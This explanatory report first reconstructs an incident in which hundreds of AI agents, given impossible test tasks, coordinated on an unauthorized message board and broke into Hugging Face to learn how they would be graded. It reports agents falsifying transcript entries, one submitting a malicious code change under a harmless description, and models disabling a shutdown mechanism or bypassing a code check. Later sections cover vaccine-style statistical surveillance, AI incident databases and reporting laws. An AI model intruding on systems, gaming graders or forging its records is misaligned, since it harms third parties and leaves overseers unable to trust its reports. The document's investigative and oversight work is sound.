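The investigators' first set of transcripts also had a selection effect, and anyone who relied on it would have missed most of the incident. OpenAI had compiled the set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check its coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and matched 25% of them.

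OpenAI then used a simpler rule and provided the transcripts of every agent in the test that had mentioned the main message board that week, 1,196 in all. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, and 93 to the exact action that sent the message. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, or a bit over 90% allowing for gaps within transcripts. With a sample of only 100, the first figure could be about 95%, but coverage would still be much better than before.

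| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too little about completeness to be confident |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Who wrote nearly every message, and that some agents had falsified parts of their records |

The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them from the others. In about 139,000 such checks, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the method was least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript. The estimates are precise enough to show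 that hundreds of agents joined on the morning of July 11, but they may not be precise enough to show which of two agents acted first.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how they would be graded, not to steal the answers to their test, which was the obvious explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. For many agents, that flaw could not work because their tasks were impossible. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

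Words such as "wanted" and "concluded" are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning before they acted and what they then did. This reasoning is better evidence than the Replit agent's statement that it panicked, because the agents wrote it at the time rather than in response to an accusation. It can still omit other things that influenced them.

An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most were interested in both. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The timeline is more convincing evidence that the grader was the main motive, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason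 to break into another company to get them. Some may still have wanted a worked solution that would satisfy the grader they imagined.

Investigators ideally choose between explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) calls this kind of work "model forensics" and lists ten cases in which alarming behavior had a more innocent explanation. In one case, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

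The same article describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that was supposed to add an automatic check to some code. Existing errors blocked its work, and in 13% of runs it got around the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing them. The researchers tested two explanations:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone. It never did.

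They then let the model choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had cheated than when it had not, so they found no substantial evidence that it was trying to hide anything. They warned, however, that the model might have realized it was being tested.

The Hugging Face investigators could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. One informative experiment would have been to tell new copies of the model that any correct answer would pass. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader, these copies should have had no reason to attack. Giving other copies only solvable tasks could have shown how much the impossible tasks contributed to the attack.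 One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigation did not cover this question.

### Records that the agents tried to change

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, an agent falsified entries by appearing to run one command while running another, or by altering the output. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning suggested that they hoped to fool the automated grader, and only rarely that they wanted to deceive people. The investigators acknowledged that they might have missed some false entries, since a skillful forgery would be hard to find.

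Tampering is easier to detect when investigators have several records of the same event. Wijk and colleagues could compare the message board with the transcripts, and Hugging Face had kept its own records, which would be harder for an agent to alter without leaving a discrepancy. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as other critical security systems.

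The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, because most transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

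These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes directly from a record of the board, so it depends little on the model's judgment. The estimate of 700 attackers depends more on how the model classified behavior, but an error of 50 or even 100 would not change the overall conclusion. Findings that something was rare are less secure. The model searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found only three to six, none of which did so. If it interpreted the transcripts too charitably or missed unusual wording, the true number could be higher.

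### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI except free access to its models. But OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any nonpublic information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Almost all the transcripts came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, and OpenAI has said agents continued to compromise its own systems after July 13.

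Critics argued that an investigation on these terms should not count as independent, since the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. The investigators partly conceded the point, writing that they had been aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had influenced decisions during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

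The criticism is strongest on the limits placed on the investigation's dates and questions. OpenAI's influence probably did not produce the findings themselves, because the company had no obvious reason to want a report that raised the number of attackers from one or two to 700 and showed that agents had falsified records. But a reader can't tell from one week of transcripts whether OpenAI missed earlier warnings, which may be the most damaging question for the company. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data, including the transcripts that revealed the falsified records, but that was the company's choice, and another developer could refuse.

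### Why 700 attackers do not give a rate

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. This rate applies only to agents that had already found the board, most of them while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks. The share of all the agents in the test that joined would be much lower. OpenAI removed the total number of agents from the report, but the share would be 3.5% if it launched 20,000 and under 1% if it launched 80,000.

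Even an exact share would be of little use for predicting what happens in other deployments, because the 700 agents did not decide independently. One agent set up the board, a few others found the way in, and hundreds followed. If the first agent had received a solvable task, perhaps none of the others would have attacked, or another agent might have set up a similar board an hour later. For estimating how often such attacks occur, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700.

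To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many comparable groups of agents companies have run, and then search their logs for the same behavior. The reconstruction makes this search easier by identifying what to look for, such as messages between agents that should be isolated. Some evidence already suggests that the behavior was not unique. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues mention similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. But nobody has published the number of runs in which agents had the opportunity to create such boards and did not.

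Such a count would also depend on how well companies monitor their agents. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after spending three weeks trying to defeat it.

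## Statistical methods that turn many reports into evidence

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let them read its logs. Outsiders rarely get such access, but they can collect reports from people who believe a system has harmed them. Each report is an anecdote from someone who chose to file it. Pooled reports can still reveal a pattern if analysts know how many to expect when nothing is wrong, or how many to expect from each group of users. Vaccine safety officials have used this method for decades, and computer scientists have recently adapted it to automated decisions.

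### How vaccine officials use expected frequencies

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination in the United States. Patients, doctors and manufacturers can file reports even if they doubt the vaccine was the cause. Staff assign standard medical terms to the symptoms, and CDC experts review the serious cases and any available medical records, as *Early Safety Findings Among Persons Aged ≥60 Years* describes. According to *Challenges in implementing yearly enhanced safety surveillance of influenza vaccination in Europe*, officials also divide the number of reports by the number of doses and watch for unusual increases.

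To interpret a rise in reports per dose, officials need a background rate. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, estimated this rate for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the VAERS reports that met the CDC's definition of myocarditis and counted those in which symptoms began within seven days of a dose.
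2. They divided these counts by the number of doses given to each age and sex group.
3. They used insurance claims from 2017 to 2019, before the vaccines existed, to calculate how many people of the same age and sex would normally enter a hospital with myocarditis in a seven-day period.
4. They compared the two rates.

The table shows some of their results for the second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, in cases per million doses.

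| Group | Reported | Expected | Reported ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Males 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.34 | 79 |
| Males 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.76 | 30 |
| Males 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.63 | 11 |
| Males 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Females 16–17 | 11.0 | 0.42 | 26 |
| Females 18–24 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 11 |
| Females 50–64 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The ratio and the number of added cases can give different impressions. Boys aged 12 to 15 had the highest ratio, but boys aged 16 and 17 had the most added cases, about 105 per million doses. Girls aged 16 and 17 also had far more myocarditis than expected, but only about 11 added cases per million doses.

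### Myocarditis, from case reports to a measured risk

The first evidence of this side effect came from doctors who noticed individual patients. *Myocarditis following mRNA vaccination against SARS-CoV-2, a case series* (King, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) described four people aged 20 to 30 who developed chest pain two to four days after a dose. The timing in reports like this one made a connection plausible, but four patients could not show whether vaccinated people got myocarditis more often than other people.

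Clinical trials had been too small to settle the question. *Four points regarding reproducibility and external statistical validity* notes that a trial with 1,500 vaccinated participants has only a 14% chance of including even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. The vaccines also went to older people first, which Oster and colleagues suggest may explain why doctors took months to discover the problem.

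On May 17, 2021, the CDC reported several cases of myocarditis after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination, particularly in younger males after a second dose, according to *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance findings in young adult patients with acute myocarditis*. By June 11, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis. In *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*, Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021) calculated 40.6 reported cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with 2.4 among older males. For females, the rates were 4.2 in the younger group and 1.0 in the older group.

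Federal vaccine advisers could then weigh the risk against the benefit. Gargano and colleagues estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would lead to 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and, over 120 days, prevent 560 hospitalizations and six deaths from COVID-19. The advisers continued to recommend the vaccines for everyone aged 12 and over, and the government added a warning about myocarditis.

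VAERS could not prove that the vaccine was the cause. *Meningococcal Vaccination*, a set of federal vaccine recommendations, explains that officials use VAERS to generate hypotheses and test them with other data. One source is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds the medical and vaccination records of about 10 million people a year, so researchers don't have to wait for anyone to file a report. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* covered 23 million residents. Males aged 16 to 24 had 5.3 times the unvaccinated rate of myocarditis after a second Pfizer dose and 13.8 times after a second Moderna dose. These ratios are lower than those from VAERS at least partly because the study counted cases over 28 days, which dilutes a risk concentrated in the first week.

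The full records also suggest how many cases VAERS missed. *COVID-19 vaccine boosters for young adults* cites two CDC estimates of myocarditis after a booster in males aged 16 and 17, one case in 41,500 boosters based on VAERS and one in 5,000 based on the Datalink. If both are accurate, only about 12% of cases were reported to VAERS. The Datalink covers about 3% of the population, so its estimate may depend on few cases. But even with many cases missing, VAERS revealed the danger to young men because their risk was so far above the expected level.

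### Complaints resolved one at a time

The CFPB, the consumer-lending regulator that penalized Apple and Goldman Sachs, also collects complaints from the public, forwards each one to the company concerned, and requires a response. Dai and colleagues contrast this with VAERS in their paper on aggregated individual reporting. The CFPB's system is designed to resolve individual complaints, while VAERS officials look for problems that appear only when many reports are combined. Under the CFPB's system, a bank could satisfy every customer who complained without fixing the fault that caused the complaints.

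Dai and colleagues also write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the complaint database as a whole have not led to enforcement or legislation. This doesn't mean that complaints have no influence, since the bureau has publicly said that they help guide its supervision and enforcement. But that statement is general, and it may be true that nobody has pointed to a case in which a statistical pattern across the database prompted an investigation. The data could probably support such an investigation, since several academic studies have found troubling patterns by analyzing the complaints together.

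### From a share of reports to a relative risk

VAERS officials can use years of medical records to estimate how much illness to expect, but a new lending or hiring system has no comparable history. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs only each group's share of the system's users. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants but files 38% of the reports of unfair denials, either the system harms that group more often or people in the group report harm more readily.

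The method separates these two explanations. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals the chance that a member files a report divided by the chance that an average user does. Each of these chances is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Therefore:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its relative reporting is at most *b*, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*.

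In the example above, the ratio of shares is 38% divided by 20%, or 1.9. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its relative risk is at least 1.9/1.25, or 1.52. But if a viral post has doubled the group's reporting relative to the average, so that *b* is 2, the same reports give a lower bound of 0.95, which is compatible with the group being no worse off than anyone else.

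Equal treatment could easily produce these reports. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, including 200 of the 20,000 in the group and 800 of the other 80,000. If 49% of the wrongly rejected applicants in the group report it and 20% of the others do, the group will file 98 of the 258 reports, or 38%.

Differences in reporting can be larger than this. *Antigenic Variability a Potential Factor in Assessing Relationship Between Guillain Barré Syndrome* mentions surveillance data on this nerve disorder after flu vaccination, with a rate four times as high among military personnel as among civilians of similar age. Stricter reporting in the military could explain the gap. Analysts cannot determine *b* from the reports alone, so they have to estimate it from other evidence or assume a value.

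With stronger assumptions, the method can also estimate how common the harm is. Suppose harmed members of the group file reports at *T* times the average user's rate, and unharmed members at *F* times that rate. If *T* is greater than *F*, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least (β − *F*)/(*T* − *F*). Dai and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.5, *F* is 1 and *T* is 2, so at least half the group suffered harm.

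For a rare harm, the result would be much lower, because most users have nothing to report, so *T* is much higher. If 1% of users suffer harm, a fifth of them report it, and nobody else files a report, the average reporting rate is 0.2%. If harmed members of the group also report a fifth of the time, *T* is 100 and *F* is zero. With β still at 1.5, the formula shows only that at least 1.5% of the group suffered harm.

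### Testing as reports arrive

These formulas treat the group's share of reports as known, but a small number of reports gives only a rough estimate. With 100 reports, a share of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so the true ratio could be about 1.4 instead of 1.9. Waiting for thousands of reports would make the estimate more precise but leave more people exposed to the harm. If an administrator instead runs an ordinary significance test after every report, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test, because any test can give a significant result by chance.

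Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the administrator checks. The simpler of their two tests counts each group's reports. After *t* reports in total, it flags a group whose share of users is *u* if the group's count exceeds:

*t*β*u* + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂*t*)²/α))

*k* is the number of groups and α is the permitted chance of any false alarm. The first term is the expected count if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. The second is a margin for random variation, which grows with the number of groups checked. With ten groups, an α of 10% and a β of 1.5, the group that has 20% of users and files 38% of reports would typically cross this threshold after about 770 reports.

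Their other test works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets part of the balance that the next report will come from that group. In the same example, the odds are set so that the bets break even on average if the group files 30% of reports, or 1.5 times its share of users. With a moderate stake, the balance might grow by 28% after each report from the group and shrink by 12% after every other report. If the group's true share of reports is 30% or less, the chance that the balance ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. The administrator flags a group when its balance reaches $100, so with ten groups the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

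If the true share is 38%, betting that fixed stake would typically reach $100 after about 320 reports, less than half as many as the counting test needs. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts the stake as reports arrive, because nobody knows the best stake in advance.

Small groups take much longer to flag. A group with 2% of users and 3.8% of reports is overrepresented by the same factor of 1.9, but the betting test would need about 4,500 reports to flag it, even with the best fixed stake. The method would therefore tend to detect harm to a small minority last, even if its members were harmed as much as those of a larger group.

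### Vaccine and mortgage results

Dai and colleagues applied the tests to the myocarditis reports in VAERS, in the order they arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and set α at 10%. They also ran a faster variant of the counting test, whose limit on false alarms is only approximate. Every run flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged them after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, almost two months before the CDC's notice. Males aged 12 to 17 were flagged after 241 to 612 reports, but most of them could not get the vaccine until May.

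This result is promising, but hindsight made the task easier. The researchers knew to search for myocarditis, whereas an official in early 2021 would have had thousands of possible symptoms to consider. The researchers suggest that doctors' case reports could have directed officials to myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine. To do this, they multiplied the share of recipients aged 18 to 29 by the share who were male, which assumes that the proportion of men was the same at every age.

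The test also ignores background rates. Oster and colleagues' expected rate of myocarditis for men aged 18 to 24 is about twice the simple average across their age and sex groups, so these men might file about twice their share of myocarditis reports even if the vaccine were harmless. A flag at a β of 2 is therefore weak evidence against the vaccine. The flags at a β of 3, which took 70 to 111 reports, are harder to explain by background rates.

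In their later paper, Dai and colleagues suggest that officials could have identified the affected group sooner by breaking down VAERS reports by demographic group. They credit later studies with showing that the problem seemed limited to younger men. But Gargano and colleagues had already broken down the reports by age and sex in June 2021, so the test might have saved two or three months. Oster and colleagues' figures also show that young women were at risk.

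The mortgage experiment was harder. Dai and colleagues used 2019 records on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a loan denial as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debts relative to income. No one had filed reports about these decisions, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. In the most favorable simulation, 90% of denied applicants with healthy ratios filed a report, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. In another, every denied applicant filed one. The least favorable simulation reversed the rates in the first, so only 10% of denied applicants with healthy ratios reported.

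The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group. The figure in brackets is that group's true relative risk.

| β | Healthy applicants report most | All denied applicants report | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
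| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups it flagged did suffer more of these denials, even when most reports came from people the researchers did not count as harmed. But a small increase in β greatly increased the number of reports needed. The standard counting test needed even more reports. At a β of 1.8, it took almost 30,000 in one simulation and had flagged no groups after 40,000 in another. The faster variant needed as few as 60 reports, but in one case it flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

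That near-miss shows why the assumption about reporting matters. In the least favorable simulation, one group's relative reporting was 2.7. With a β of 1.6, the guaranteed relative risk is only 1.6/2.7, or 0.59, which does not rule out a harmless system. The test did better than its guarantee in most runs, but an administrator with only the reports would not know whether this run was one of them.

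The definition of harm also allows an innocent explanation for a flag. Suppose 60% of one group's applicants have healthy debt ratios, compared with 40% of another's, and a bank denies 10% of the applicants with healthy ratios in each group. These denials would affect 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, even though the bank treated applicants with healthy ratios the same in both groups. A flag, like the raw approval gaps at Upstart, is therefore only a reason to investigate the lender.

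### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a broader system called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. For example, a hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes could find that the software repeatedly makes mistakes in notes from visits about pregnancy complications. The hospital could then warn its maternity staff and notify the developer. Databases of news stories about AI don't meet this definition, because they collect separate events from many systems.

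Choosing an administrator involves a trade-off. A developer knows when it updated its product and can fix a fault itself, but it can also ignore or hide embarrassing results. An outside organization can publish what it finds or support a lawsuit, but it may have no information beyond the reports. A business customer, such as the hospital, can change how its own staff use the software and pressure the supplier. According to Dai and colleagues, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

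In 2020 and 2021 the nonprofit Mozilla collected reports from the public through RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. The participants were volunteers, so their experience may not match that of YouTube's users as a whole. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change its software.

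FairFare collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out how much they earn and whether companies underpay them. The resulting statistics helped drivers organize and contributed to legislation. A driver who suspects underpayment can show only a few fares, but pooling fares from many drivers gives organizers an average to present to lawmakers. Such projects are often hard to sustain. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension for auditing drivers' pay, no longer exists, and many outside audits depend on foundation grants.

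### Unknown users, coordinated reports and invisible harms

An administrator can't tell whether a group is overrepresented without knowing its share of users. If the group in the earlier example made up 30% of users instead of 20%, the ratio of shares would fall from 1.9 to 1.27, and with a *b* of 1.25 the lower bound would be only 1.01. Companies often keep user demographics private or never collect them. The Workday data exchanged before trial, for instance, contains no ages. Dai and colleagues argue that statisticians can estimate missing shares by standard methods, but those methods still require some data about users.

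Coordinated reporting can easily produce a false pattern. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and has filed 20 of 100 reports. If an online campaign adds 29 reports in the group's name, its share rises to 38%. The sequential tests don't prevent this because they limit only false alarms about who files reports and don't check whether the reports are true. A news story that leads many honest users to report at once can also distort the results of the basic version of the method, which assumes that reports arrive independently.

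Checking the reports helps. Of the 1,991 myocarditis reports that Oster and colleagues examined, 1,626 met the CDC's definition, 208 did not, and 157 needed more information. An AI developer could similarly compare a reported conversation with its logs, which would expose fakes like the screenshots that Google complained about. An outside administrator usually can't do this. It could ask for more evidence with each report, but that would discourage some honest people from reporting.

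Comparing groups also can't detect a fault that harms everyone equally. If ChatGPT flattered all its users to the same extent, no age group or sex would stand out. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping people by the batch of medicine they received, which partly solves this problem. An AI developer could similarly group conversations by model version. If a new version accounted for 10% of conversations but 40% of complaints, the update would deserve investigation, although publicity about it might also have attracted complaints.

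The hardest problem is harm that its victims don't notice. Suppose a group with 20% of users files 15% of reports. It looks better off than average, but if its members file only a third as many reports per harm as the average user, its relative risk is 0.75 divided by one-third, or 2.25. The test flags only groups that file too many reports, so it would miss this one. In hiring, nearly every group may underreport harm. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, far too few for any of these tests or for a better formula. An analyst would need employers' records of whom the software had scored and whom it had rejected.

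## AI incident databases and reporting rules

Tests on pooled reports need many reports about one system and some idea of who uses it. The best-known public collections of AI failures provide neither. They gather news stories about many systems, so they are closer to archives of anecdotes than to vaccine monitoring. Governments have begun to require some incidents to be reported by law. These rules cover far fewer incidents but could reveal facts that never reach the news.

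### How the AI Incident Database builds a record

McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news story, and editors turn the submissions into records.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that editors follow. Each article, court filing or official notice is a "report," and the event it describes is an "incident." Editors add a later lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event to the existing incident. The Apple Card tweets and New York's investigation would therefore belong to one incident, and a thousand news stories about the attack on Hugging Face would normally count as one incident. This keeps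 publicity from inflating the number of incidents, although publicity still affects which events get into the database.

To create an incident record, editors need a source that describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or a near miss. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They then label the developer, the organization that used the system, the people harmed and the technology involved.

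Editors do not investigate whether every claim is true. Atherton and McGregor describe the database's contents as "publicly documented allegations" and recommend words such as "reportedly" until a company admits the event or a court or regulator confirms it. By this standard, the age limit at iTutorGroup would remain an allegation because the company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

A report of a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, does not count as an incident. Editors file it as an "issue," their term for a hazard they can't yet tie to a specific harm. The paired résumé tests would be issues, whereas one rejected applicant's lawsuit could be an incident. This rule makes sense for a catalog of events, but a count of incidents therefore consists mostly of anecdotes and leaves out much of the systematic research.

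### The OECD monitor and labor incidents

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, launched an AI incidents monitor in 2023. Software does most of the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how the monitor operated in August 2024. A commercial service called Event Registry scanned news from around the world, grouped stories into incidents and classified the harms with machine learning. The monitor took each incident's headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic, so a popular site's version could displace one by a local reporter who knew the case better.

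Ledford wanted to know whether labor policymakers could rely on the two collections. He searched the OECD monitor for US incidents since January 2023 that affected workers and found 600, linked to 6,744 news stories. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so he searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace," and read the results. He judged that 57 involved harm or risk to people at work.

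These totals aren't comparable, because the 600 cover 19 months in one country and the 57 come from the whole database. The monitor marked 35% of its 600 as "future threats," which leaves about 390 that might describe past harm. Its label for workers included both engineers under pressure to build AI systems and people whose jobs AI had changed. A policymaker could report 600, 390 or 57 incidents, depending on the source and the definition.

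The reliance on news also affected which workers appeared in the monitor. Its labor incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. AI may have harmed actors and writers more than warehouse workers, or journalists may simply have written about actors and writers more.

News stories also supply the explanations for incidents. Ledford found that articles about Amazon's abandoned résumé tool framed the case differently, and that some blamed sexist training data. Outsiders don't know what Amazon had trained the software to predict, so a database that took its labels from those articles could record a journalist's guess as the cause.

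Ledford concluded that neither collection was detailed or reliable enough to guide labor policy. That is fair if the aim is to measure how many workers AI harms, or in which industries, but it underrates the collections as a source of examples of what can go wrong. His search for "scheduling" found six incidents, all involving controversial software that sets workers' shifts, and from six cases a regulator can learn what to ask employers about.

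### Why a rising count is not a rising failure rate

As Santoro argues, a rise in a database's yearly total does not by itself show that AI is failing more often. Suppose a database records 200 chatbot incidents one year and 400 the next, while the number of conversations triples. Recorded incidents per conversation would have fallen by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to cover an incident, the true rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

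For most kinds of AI, nobody has the figures to make this correction. Santoro points out that for deepfakes, an analyst could divide the incident count by the number of fake files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. No registry tracks how people use the software that makes deepfakes.

Self-driving cars are his exception, since regulators know their mileage. Suppose one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The second crashes twice as often per mile, though a list of incidents would make the first look worse. The comparison assumes similar driving conditions, since a mile on an empty highway is easier than a mile in a city center.

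An overall rate can also hide harm to one group, so Santoro wants health-care denominators broken down by patients' race, gender, insurance status and type of care. He is an adviser to a project run by the AI Incident Database and two research groups that estimates rates of harm and the scale of deployment, then classifies types of incident from rare to endemic. Its results will depend on how well the researchers can estimate usage that companies keep private.

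### What the databases are good for

The people who run the AI Incident Database accept much of this criticism. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible denominator. They expect the collection to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and note that merging duplicate labels can change a company's count even when no new incident has occurred. They consider the database most useful as a record of documented events and of how institutions responded.

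Incident databases are useful even if they can't measure how often failures happen. A team building a coding agent can learn from the Replit case to separate live databases from test copies, however often such deletions occur. The records also include recalls, fines and corrections, so the team can see what other companies tried. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety record to the same practice of collecting and studying failures.

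The comparison with aviation makes the databases look somewhat more informative than they are. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, while a database editor usually has only what a journalist found out. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The databases' defenders can also overstate what the counts show. McGregor calls his database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and mentions that The Guardian used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale." Many readers would take both phrases as claims about frequency, but counts based on news reports are weak evidence of frequency.

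### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require, or will soon require, certain companies to report serious incidents. The two state laws cover developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
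| What | Death or serious harm to health; serious damage to property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Critical safety incidents" | Qualifying safety incidents |
| To whom | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
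| Effective | In practice, from December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU revised its timetable in July 2026, so many older summaries give the wrong dates. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, and the amendments reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left its deadlines unchanged. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and it will have little to apply to until the rules defining those systems take effect. That will now happen on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

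Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which will pass the information to a national regulator. Patterns should be easier to spot if one office receives reports about the same company from several countries. Separately, since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

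California's definition of an incident is narrow. According to the National Law Review, it covers unauthorized access to a model or a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

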